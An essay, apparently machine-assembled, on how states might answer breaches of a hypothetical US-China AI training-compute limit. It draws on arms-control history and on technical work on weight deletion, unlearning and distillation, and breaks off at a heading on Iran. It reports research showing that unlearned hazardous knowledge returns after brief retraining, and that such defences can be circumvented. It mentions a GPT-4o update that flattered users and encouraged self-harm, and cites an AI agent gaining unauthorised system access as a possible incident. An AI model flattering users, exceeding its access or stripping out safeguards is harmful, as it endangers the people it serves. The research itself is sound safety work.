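# Answering Breaches of AI Limits in Kind: Irreversible Gains, Compounding Leads and Reversible Responses

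## What is a matched response, and why might AI be different from missiles?

A matched response answers a breach of an agreement with a step of about the same kind and size. Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each, and one of them builds up to 120. The other builds 20 extra of its own and offers to scrap them once its rival returns to 100. Arms-control partners have often relied on such responses, or the threat of them, to hold an agreement together. Ideally the response is also reversible, meaning that the country that made it can withdraw it and leave both countries roughly where they stood before.

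The same practice may not work for treaties that limit artificial intelligence. A typical proposal would cap the computation that a country may spend on training one AI model. If China or the United States exceeded such a cap, the other could answer with an equally large training run and try to take it back once its rival complied. But nobody can reliably take back a trained model, and a country that has one may be able to use it to build the next one faster. No such cap bound the two countries in early December 2026, so any argument about enforcing one concerns a possible agreement.

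### Keeping an agreement with no court above it

People keep private contracts partly because a court can make them pay for breaking them. Great powers have no such court above them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. A government that signs an arms limit must therefore ask what its rival will do once the limit becomes inconvenient, knowing that the rival is asking the same thing.

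Each government may well prefer to cheat. Suppose each would most like to exceed the limit while the other keeps it, would next prefer that both keep it, then an open race, and would least like to be the only one holding back. If they faced this choice only once, each would do better to cheat whatever the other did. But they face it year after year, so a government that cheats gains an advantage only until its rival responds. After that it is in an open race, which it likes less than the agreement it had. Cheating is worthwhile only if the brief advantage outweighs all the worse years that follow.

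Reciprocity means treating a partner as the partner treats you. Tit-for-tat is a strict form of it. A player starts by cooperating, then copies whatever the other side did last time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous around 1980, when he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play one another in a repeated game where each side could cooperate or cheat. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program in the field. It won, and then won a larger second tournament. It never cheats first and it punishes at once, but it also goes back to cooperating as soon as the other side does. This matters because a violator who expects the punishment to continue regardless has no reason to come back to the agreement.

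Applying the rule from a computer game to real weapons requires four assumptions that the game builds in. The other side must see the breach and be able to judge its size. Its response must offset what the violator gained, and the other side must be able to withdraw that response when the violator returns to the limit.

Detecting a breach takes time, even with satellites and spies. The detection lag is the time between the start of a breach and the other side's confidence that it has happened, and the violator keeps its advantage throughout without facing a response. The size of the response matters because one that is too small leaves cheating worthwhile, while one that is too large looks like a new breach and invites a further response. If two players both follow tit-for-tat and one misreads a single move, they can go on punishing each other in turn indefinitely. A response that costs as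 much as the breach also may not offset the violator's gain. For example, twenty extra missiles do not cancel a rival's secret advance in finding submarines.

### The missiles that went home

The standard example of a response that achieved its aim and was then reversed is NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. However, NATO was responding to a Soviet build-up, not to a breach of an agreement. From 1976 the Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe's capitals from Soviet territory. The arms agreements of the 1970s covered longer-range weapons and did not limit the SS-20.

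On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers agreed that the United States would station 572 single-warhead missiles in Western Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) and would offer Moscow negotiations to limit such weapons on both sides. Deployment would not begin until 1983, which left four years for bargaining. Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, and the United States offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Moscow refused. The first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983, the first Pershings reached West Germany later that month, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

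The two sides resumed talks in 1985. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, including every Pershing II and SS-20 except a few that went to museums. American crews burned out the Pershings' rocket motors and sawed the cruise missiles in half while Soviet inspectors watched.

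It is debatable how much the American missiles contributed to this outcome. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and had his own reasons to cut military spending, and a different Soviet leader might have kept answering each deployment with another. But the episode does show that a large military response can be undone, and it is fairly clear why this one could be. Satellites could photograph SS-20 bases, and analysts could count launchers and multiply by three to estimate the number of warheads. The Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, which gave Moscow a worry comparable to the one it had created. The missiles were large objects that crews could load onto aircraft and fly home.

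Even so, the reversal was only partial. The treaty let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, and engineers still knew how to build more. The two countries gave up the finished missiles and the freedom to make more unobserved, and inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in each country for thirteen years. Rebuilding would have taken long enough for the other side to notice.

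The INF Treaty eventually ran into trouble over detecting violations. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, and American officials dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. If the American account is right, the public accusation came about six years after the first tests, even though the missile had to fly across open country during tests. Detection may have come sooner.

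### What a training run leaves behind

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that finds good values for them. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks, measures its errors, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. "Compute" means either the processing capacity of those chips or the amount of calculation they perform. Because the chips are expensive and use a lot of power, many proposals for limiting AI would limit training compute.

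A training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. To deploy the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, and the model starts answering questions, writing software or controlling other programs. The users may be outside customers, the developer's own staff, or the state that trained the model. Internal use can include research on the next model, and outsiders may see little of it.

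### Two difficulties that can come apart

The first difference from missiles is irreversibility. A government can delete a file of weights in front of inspectors, but it cannot easily prove that no copy survives elsewhere. If one country trains a forbidden model and its rival responds by training an equally capable one, both are then above the limit, and each would find it hard to believe the other's promise to return to it. This pattern is called a ratchet because each breach and each response raises the level of capability, and nothing lowers it.

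Compounding is a separate problem. A lead compounds when the capability a country has already gained speeds up its further gains, for example if a model that writes code and runs experiments shortens the work on its successor. How strong this effect is remains disputed. As an invented example, suppose a forbidden run puts one country four months ahead, and its rival needs six months to become confident that the run took place. If the lead holds steady, the rival can close it with a run of the same size. If the lead grows by a tenth every month, it reaches about seven months by the time the rival is ready to respond. A matching run worth four months of progress then leaves the rival about three months behind, with the gap still widening.

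Either problem can occur alone. A forbidden model might be very good at interpreting radar signals but useless for AI research. Its owner's gain is permanent because the weights will not go away, but the lead does not grow. A rival can offset it completely by training an equivalent, though both then have a better radar model for good. A country might instead install more AI chips than an agreement allows, sell services that run on them, and spend the income on more chips. Its lead compounds, but inspectors can count the chips, switch them off and ship them away, so the country could return to the limit much as the superpowers did in 1991. Until then, the rival's difficulty is keeping up.

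Compounding leads and irreversible gains are harder to respond to together than separately, because they push the responding government in opposite directions. Each month of waiting widens the gap, so the government has reason to act early and do more than match the breach. But because the gains are irreversible, it also has reason to wait for firm evidence. If it starts its own forbidden run in response to a false alarm, it will have permanently broken the agreement when there was no breach to answer.

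### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries whose limits would matter most, have so far agreed to talk. In May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The plan became more definite with Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel between the two governments for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same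 two results but uses the term "AI".

Neither side had yet settled what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could be somewhat useful to a future agreement on training, because a government that noticed something suspicious could ask about it before responding. But it would not reveal a forbidden training run, since it carries only what each side chooses to report.

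The dialogue was under way by 11 November, when *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent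 says* (2026).

The written statements after the Shenzhen meeting omitted the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers how armed forces use AI, but not how AI is trained. It looks like a poor candidate for enforcement by matched response because, from outside, a strike that a commander approved could look identical to one that a machine ordered.

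In trade, by contrast, the US and China already practise reciprocity. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. One was readily available. China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to lapse later that month, according to The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Either government can impose or lift measures like these within days.

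A limit on training looked unlikely at the end of the year. The September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump's own remarks about regulation were mixed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA also quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that a stronger agreement may not be possible because China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up. If he is right, a freeze would require China to accept second place.

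Trump and Xi's next chance to meet is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December (Gândul, *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026), at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. AI is one of the summit's three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. But a White House official said in September that the United States would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). AsiaOne expected Trump and Xi to finish a round of tariff cuts in Miami and settle the fate of their trade truce.

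## What exactly cannot be undone after a forbidden training run?

Besides the finished model, a forbidden training run leaves the developer with copies of the weights, the methods its engineers worked out, the text and code the model has produced, the chips used for training, and perhaps a successor built with the model's help. A government could give up some of these within days and prove it to a rival, but it could not give up others even if it wanted to.

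### Wiping one machine

An ordinary delete command usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where a file sits, so an owner who wants the weights gone overwrites the storage. Computer scientists have had a way to prove such an erasure, called a proof of secure erasure, since 2010. They designed it to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices without opening them up. The method relies on memory having a fixed size. If a device can show that random-looking data fills all of its memory, there is no room left for anything else.

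Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a two-stage check that a device has erased its memory. The verifier sends the device a short random number, and the device computes a long series of values from it, storing them until its memory is full. The verifier then asks for the value at a randomly chosen location, times the reply, and repeats this many times. A device that has kept some of its old data won't have room for all the values, and recomputing a missing one takes longer than the verifier allows.

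The proof gets stronger with more questions. If a device has reserved a tenth of its memory for something else, each question has a nine in ten chance of missing the gap, so the device's chance of passing 71 questions is 0.9 to the power of 71, or about one in 1,800. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, give a similar figure for a real protocol. On a device with eight kilobytes of memory, 71 questions show that 90 per cent of it has been erased, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. They ran seven protocols on three small devices and found the approach feasible, though a slow device could need several seconds.

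AI servers hold billions of times more data. *Memory Wipes*, a Substack post by samdorey, adapted the method to Nvidia's H200 chips and scaled the results up to one tray of the larger GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. Less than a gigabyte, about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, should remain unwiped to hold the software that does the wiping. A whole model hidden on the disks would occupy a fifteenth of them, so by the arithmetic above about a hundred questions would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time.

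These tests measured speed and did not show whether the method would resist a determined state. The operator must also wipe all connected machines at the same time, or data could move from a disk not yet wiped to one already checked. Still, for hardware that inspectors can see, a convincing erasure seems to take machines out of service for only about a day.

### Copies nobody can count

An erasure proof covers only the machine under test. Designers of these protocols have long known that a device can cheat by passing the questions to a second device that holds the answers. Most older protocols therefore assumed an isolated device, such as one inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead rely on the time limit, so that help from far away arrives too late. Both methods show the verifier that no second machine helped with the test, but a second machine could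 still hold the weights, so an operator could copy the file in March, pass the test in April and load the copy in May.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". The weights of the leading openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and training spreads copies around, because a developer runs many instances of the model on different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run might not prove that every copy is gone, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical traces of a chip's activity. This would be much easier for the developer than for a spy, since the developer has the machines.

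Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should act early to keep the option of preventing dangerous models. His point about copies does not depend on that conclusion. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A copy is also easy to use. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

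A developer that keeps good records can find and overwrite its copies of the weights, though it loses the model and whatever it spent on the run. The difficulty is proving the deletion to a distrustful rival, who has to allow for a drive that the inspectors never saw, so the slogan "weights cannot be untrained" is misleading. Weights are also easier to hide than missiles, because a terabyte fits on a drive in a desk drawer, while a missile needs a launcher and a crew that satellites might find.

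Even a government that deletes its own model cannot be completely sure that no copy remains, because an employee or a foreign intelligence service may have taken one. This is one reason to catch a run before it ends.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, even that company cannot delete every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which had more than three million downloads a month. Nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

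### Removing one ability and keeping the model

A violator might ask to keep its model and remove only the ability that caused alarm, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Machine unlearning attempts this by adjusting a model after training. A common approach trains the model to answer poorly on chosen material while preserving its answers on everything else. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights, where someone could recover it.

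Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined this distinction precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if the true answer were 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the weights after unlearning, U(θ), carry no information about the answer Y.

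Since they could not measure this directly, they tried to recover the facts. They worked mainly with Llama 3, an openly available model with eight billion weights, and with sets of questions it could already answer, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, applied unlearning to all five, then retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They had chosen facts with little connection to one another, so learning four groups should not have helped with the fifth unless the answers were still in the weights. For all three unlearning methods, accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of the original model's level.

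This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing earns some marks. In a hypothetical case where the original model scored 70 per cent and guessing would score 25, a recovery of 88 per cent means a score of about 62, which is roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. On the other hand, Deeb and Roger found evidence that unlearning looks more robust when the facts entered the model in a separate, later phase of training, so tests built on such facts may overstate how well it works.

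More recent tests have not changed the general picture much. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on another model with eight billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model scored between 20 and 34 per cent, close to guessing. In one retraining setting, an average of 23 to 70 training steps, depending on the method, brought the score back to between 61 and 64 per cent. Recovery was slower in the gentlest setting, where one method held the score at about 31 per cent, but someone trying to restore the knowledge would choose a setting that works. The paper also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down retraining. The attacker does this by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly.

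Recovery does not require bad intent. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models tend to recover unlearned content after further training on harmless data that excludes it. According to a summary of this research in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), this can happen even when the new training questions are about different fictional authors and share only their sentence structure with the unlearned ones. A state that had honestly removed a capability from a model might bring it back through a routine update.

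Some unlearning results are better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) had models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then trained them further on a random tenth of the removed material. It measured how short an opening a model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. Models treated with the best combination of methods stayed close to one that had never seen the material. However, this attack used only one per cent of the full dataset, and a state trying to recover a lost capability could do far more.

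The most promising way to remove a capability is to start again with fresh weights, using distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model trained on English and Korean text and trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English, until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster, so its weights still held traces of Korean that its outputs did not reveal. A student with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

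Lee and colleagues then applied ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the results into fresh networks. The new networks resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained without the unwanted material. They did less well where the initial unlearning had been poor. Lee and colleagues also found a variant that needs less compute, which damages the unlearned weights with random noise and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest, it matched the robustness of full retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The language model in these experiments had 100 million weights, one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model.

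A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into openly released models. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks in some models but was ineffective in one attempt on gpt-oss, and that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic. One filter used less than one per cent of the compute of the training run that followed, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

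Neither remedy suits a breach that has already happened. Filtering comes before training, so a violator would have to start the run again. Distillation could itself break the limit. If the forbidden run used twice the permitted compute, a repair using 60 to 80 per cent as much would take 1.2 to 1.6 times the limit, and would be a second breach unless the agreement allowed for it. The abilities that matter most to a rival may also be the hardest to separate. These experiments removed facts, a language and types of arithmetic, but none tried to remove an ability to speed up AI research while keeping ordinary programming, and the two presumably overlap. Finally, every form of unlearning leaves the original weights in existence until the owner deletes them, and there may be uncounted copies.

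### Students, generated data and successors

Distillation can also preserve a forbidden model's abilities after its weights are deleted. A student model trained on the outputs of the intact forbidden model acquires many of its abilities in a different set of weights. An inspector who then searched every disk for the deleted weights would find no match, and training a much smaller student might take less compute than the limit allows.

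The student needs only the teacher's outputs, which can be ordinary text. Developers already generate such synthetic data to train other models. A billion words of English take up about six gigabytes, less than a hundredth the size of a one-terabyte model, and the file may contain nothing that identifies its source. The owner can delete it, but a rival would find this even harder to confirm than deletion of the weights. The file's value depends on its contents. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would, though that is probably an extreme case.

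The forbidden model may also have helped to design or code a successor. The successor's owner can delete it too, but a state that had returned to the limit would want to keep its permitted models, and its rival would want to know whether any of them descended from the forbidden one. The developer could hand over a training transcript, which records how it produced the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating a small section of the transcript in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that it yields the declared weights. It estimates that this would take one to six years to develop, and warns that inspectors may never know whether a different transcript could have led to the same weights.

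*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), which concerns people's right to have their personal data deleted, describes a similar obstacle. A model's weights can be identical whether or not a particular item was in its training data, so nobody can tell from the weights whether the item was used. The paper proposes that the developer prove each round of training and each removal, and show that the data did not return later. That requires a complete record from the beginning, which a secret run would not have. If the forbidden model only suggested a better design for its successor, an accurate record of the successor's training could show no sign of it.

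### Methods, and gains that need no new model

Engineers learn from a large run which designs work, which data helps and which shortcuts fail. A government can destroy their notes and code, but the engineers will remember much of what they learned. Barnett rates continued progress in training methods as "almost impossible" to reverse. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because few people can advance the frontier. This could discourage further research, but it would not erase what the researchers already know.

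Better methods also reduce the value of deletion. Estimates that Barnett collects suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a forbidden run took 90 days, a year later the same chips could match its result in 30 days at the low estimate, or a day and a half at the high one. Even if the violator proved that it had deleted every copy, its rival would still be relying on it not to train the model again.

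A new method also strengthens permitted runs. If a technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a run at the limit can match what previously took a run twice that size. It is unclear how much of this knowledge depends on the forbidden run, since developers probably learn a good deal from small experiments that the limit would allow.

Some gains do not come from training a new model. Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these non-model gains and divide them into three kinds. Inference gains come from using more compute each time a model runs, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Systems gains come from the software around a model, often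 called a scaffold, which gives it tools or coordinates several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combines a model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gains come from combining a model with restricted resources, such as classified data.

An inference gain lasts only while its owner keeps paying for the extra compute, so switching off the chips ends it. A scaffold is much harder to take back. It costs little compared with pretraining, and once people know the recipe it "proliferates freely", as Goemans and colleagues put it. A state that had developed a scaffold for a forbidden model could delete the model and use the scaffold with a permitted one. The scaffold might work less well, since complex scaffolds can gain more from a stronger model, but the state would still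 keep some of its gain. It would also keep any classified data after deleting the model, though it would usually have held that data before the breach.

### The chips

The chips are the easiest part to give back, because a training run does not use them up. In the simplest arrangement Barnett describes, a state powers off or disconnects its chips and lets inspectors from rival states check them, but the owner then loses all the permitted work the chips could have done. Inspectors could instead monitor what the chips compute. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), it may be possible to verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if governments make serious efforts. One scheme would require special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had checked.

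Inspectors can remove only the chips they know about. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may keep inspectors out of military sites. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse. A state that lost its chips would still have the model weights and methods, but it could do less with them. A small cluster can run one copy of a model, but running thousands of copies for AI research takes far more hardware.

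The table ranks what a forbidden run leaves behind by how fully a state could undo it and show a rival that it had done so. The ranking is a judgement based on the methods available in late 2026.

| What remains | Can the owner remove it? | Can a rival verify the removal? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at known sites | Yes, by switching them off or shipping them away | Yes, by inspection | Loss of permitted work |
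| Gains from extra compute during use | Yes, they end when the compute does | Yes, for known chips | Weaker performance |
| Weights on a known machine | Yes, by overwriting | Probably, with an erasure proof | About a day out of service, and loss of the model |
| Chips at hidden sites | Yes | Only if the rival learns of the sites | Intrusive inspections |
| One ability within a model | Partly; distillation works best in small tests | Only in part, by trying to retrain it | Up to most of the compute of a new run |
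| Copies of weights at unknown sites | Yes, if the owner can find them all | No known method | Loss of the model |
| Students and other successors | Yes | No, if the developer hides their origin | Loss of later models |
| Data the model generated | Yes, if the owner can find every copy | No known method | Loss of the data |
| Published weights | No | Does not apply | No price would be enough |
| Methods and known scaffold designs | No | Does not apply | No price would be enough |

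## Have states faced irreversible gains before?

Governments have already had to respond to gains that nobody could take back, most clearly when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and when Iran moved step by step away from its 2015 nuclear deal. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves the state with only what its scientists learned. By contrast, the missiles that NATO withdrew after 1987 were valuable mainly as hardware, so scrapping them removed most of the threat.

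### A moratorium without a treaty

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 116 nuclear devices between them, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. Moscow announced in March that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if the other two did, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

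The moratorium rested on public announcements, with no signed limit and no inspectors. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). Time reported that year that the Soviet Union had said it would not test until another country did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, began testing in 1960. It is therefore arguable whether the Soviet resumption was strictly a breach, though both superpowers had held back for almost three years.

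By 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to expect the other to resume nuclear testing first. The American military was pressing for new tests, and a panel of scientists advised President John F. Kennedy to resume if the Geneva talks did not make timely progress, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American analysts thought Soviet leaders had probably been waiting for Washington to resume first and take the blame. They also pointed to military motives for Soviet testing, above all missile defence, and to the crisis over Berlin.

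Moscow announced its return to testing at the end of August 1961, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Its official explanation was that the Western powers were using inspection as a pretext to avoid an agreement, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, later said that his country could not let the United States keep its advantage in weapons. That advantage was real, at least in the number of tests. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 194 American tests and 83 Soviet ones before the moratorium. The counts for the following years are:

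| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

### What the Soviet tests taught

The autumn series consisted of more than 40 explosions in about two months, mostly in the atmosphere. Kennedy put the largest at 58 megatons, though other estimates are nearer 50. Analysts believed that Soviet crews had been preparing the test sites for many months, so although the United States detected the explosions immediately, it had no time to prepare a response.

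American monitors collected radioactive debris from the explosions, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe used it to identify the kinds of device the Soviet Union had tested. Bethe, Foster and colleagues (1962), in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16*, concluded that the tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons should have given Soviet scientists "very solid knowledge of the functioning of thermonuclear weapons", but that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in some of the lightest warheads. The assessment came about four and a half months after the first explosion.

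Kennedy addressed the public on 2 March 1962, in a speech which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said that the Soviet tests had not made the Soviet Union superior, but that they had given its laboratories a mass of data to analyse over the next two or three years, in preparation for another series that would confirm and extend the findings. He worried less about the existing gain than about what Soviet scientists could build on it if the West stood still.

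### Kennedy's two responses

On 3 September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require international inspection. The Soviet Union kept testing, and two days later Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. His reasons that week were largely about resolve. In a letter to Macmillan, Kennedy (1961), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, wrote that the gravest danger was that "we may seem less determined than Khrushchev", the Soviet leader.

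This first response was quick and produced little fallout, but it was weak. Underground testing went more slowly than expected and yielded poorer measurements. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that without atmospheric tests the United States could not make up for everything the Soviet Union had achieved, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He added that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, was not too worried about this.

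Kennedy's second response was a series of atmospheric tests over the Pacific, which ran from 25 April to early November 1962 and started nearly eight months after the Soviet series began. Kennedy said he had not wanted to rush into imitating the Soviet tests, and his advisers chose experiments based on what the United States needed to know. The most important would measure how high-altitude explosions affected radar and missiles, which underground tests could not show. Counting every kind of test, the two countries' totals for 1961 and 1962 were fairly close, at 106 American and 138 Soviet explosions.

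Some of the people around Kennedy doubted that he needed to answer with atmospheric tests. Macmillan did not think a Soviet breach obliged the United States to respond in kind. Wiesner believed American security would survive if the country held off on atmospheric tests for the time being. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, expected restraint to win over non-aligned countries.

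A White House paper from early 1962, later published by the State Department, considers the more cautious option of preparing tests but carrying them out only if the Soviet Union tested again. Many of the government's experts thought a standstill would be safe enough even after the Soviet series, but the paper rejects the option because good scientists would not stay focused on experiments that might never happen, while a Soviet government could prepare in secret, pick an excuse, and surprise the West again. Kennedy made the same argument in his address and vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

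Kennedy offered to call off the atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union signed a treaty with effective inspection before the tests were due to start in late April. This resembles NATO's later offer to cancel its missiles, but the exchange would have been less even, because the Soviet Union would have kept everything it had learned from its autumn tests while the United States gave up its chance to catch up in the atmosphere. Kennedy was willing to leave a one-sided, irreversible gain in place if he could be sure that no further gains would follow. He could accept this because his advisers did not think the existing gain was decisive.

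### A different limit

Moscow turned down the offer and tested heavily again in 1962. But an American committee judged that the Soviet gains in the weapons it reviewed, mostly below one megaton, were not of major military significance, according to the State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27* (1963).

The two sides came close to agreeing on inspections but did not. Early in 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, as Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative*. They needed inspections mainly for underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes, so the negotiators left these tests out of the ban. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

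Cooperation had therefore resumed within two years, but it was more limited than before. Neither superpower had tested at all under the moratorium, whereas both tested underground for almost three decades under the treaty. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even helped weapons development by making underground testing routine. The new limit let both sides keep what they had learned and stopped the kind of test that each could most easily detect. A total ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

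It is hard to say how much the American tests contributed to the treaty. The White House paper predicted that Soviet leaders would accept limits only once they saw that they could not "have it both ways", and the treaty came after the American series, which fits Kennedy's theory. But Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, and by then both leaders had been through the Cuban missile crisis and Moscow had fallen out with Beijing.

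### Iran's reversible steps

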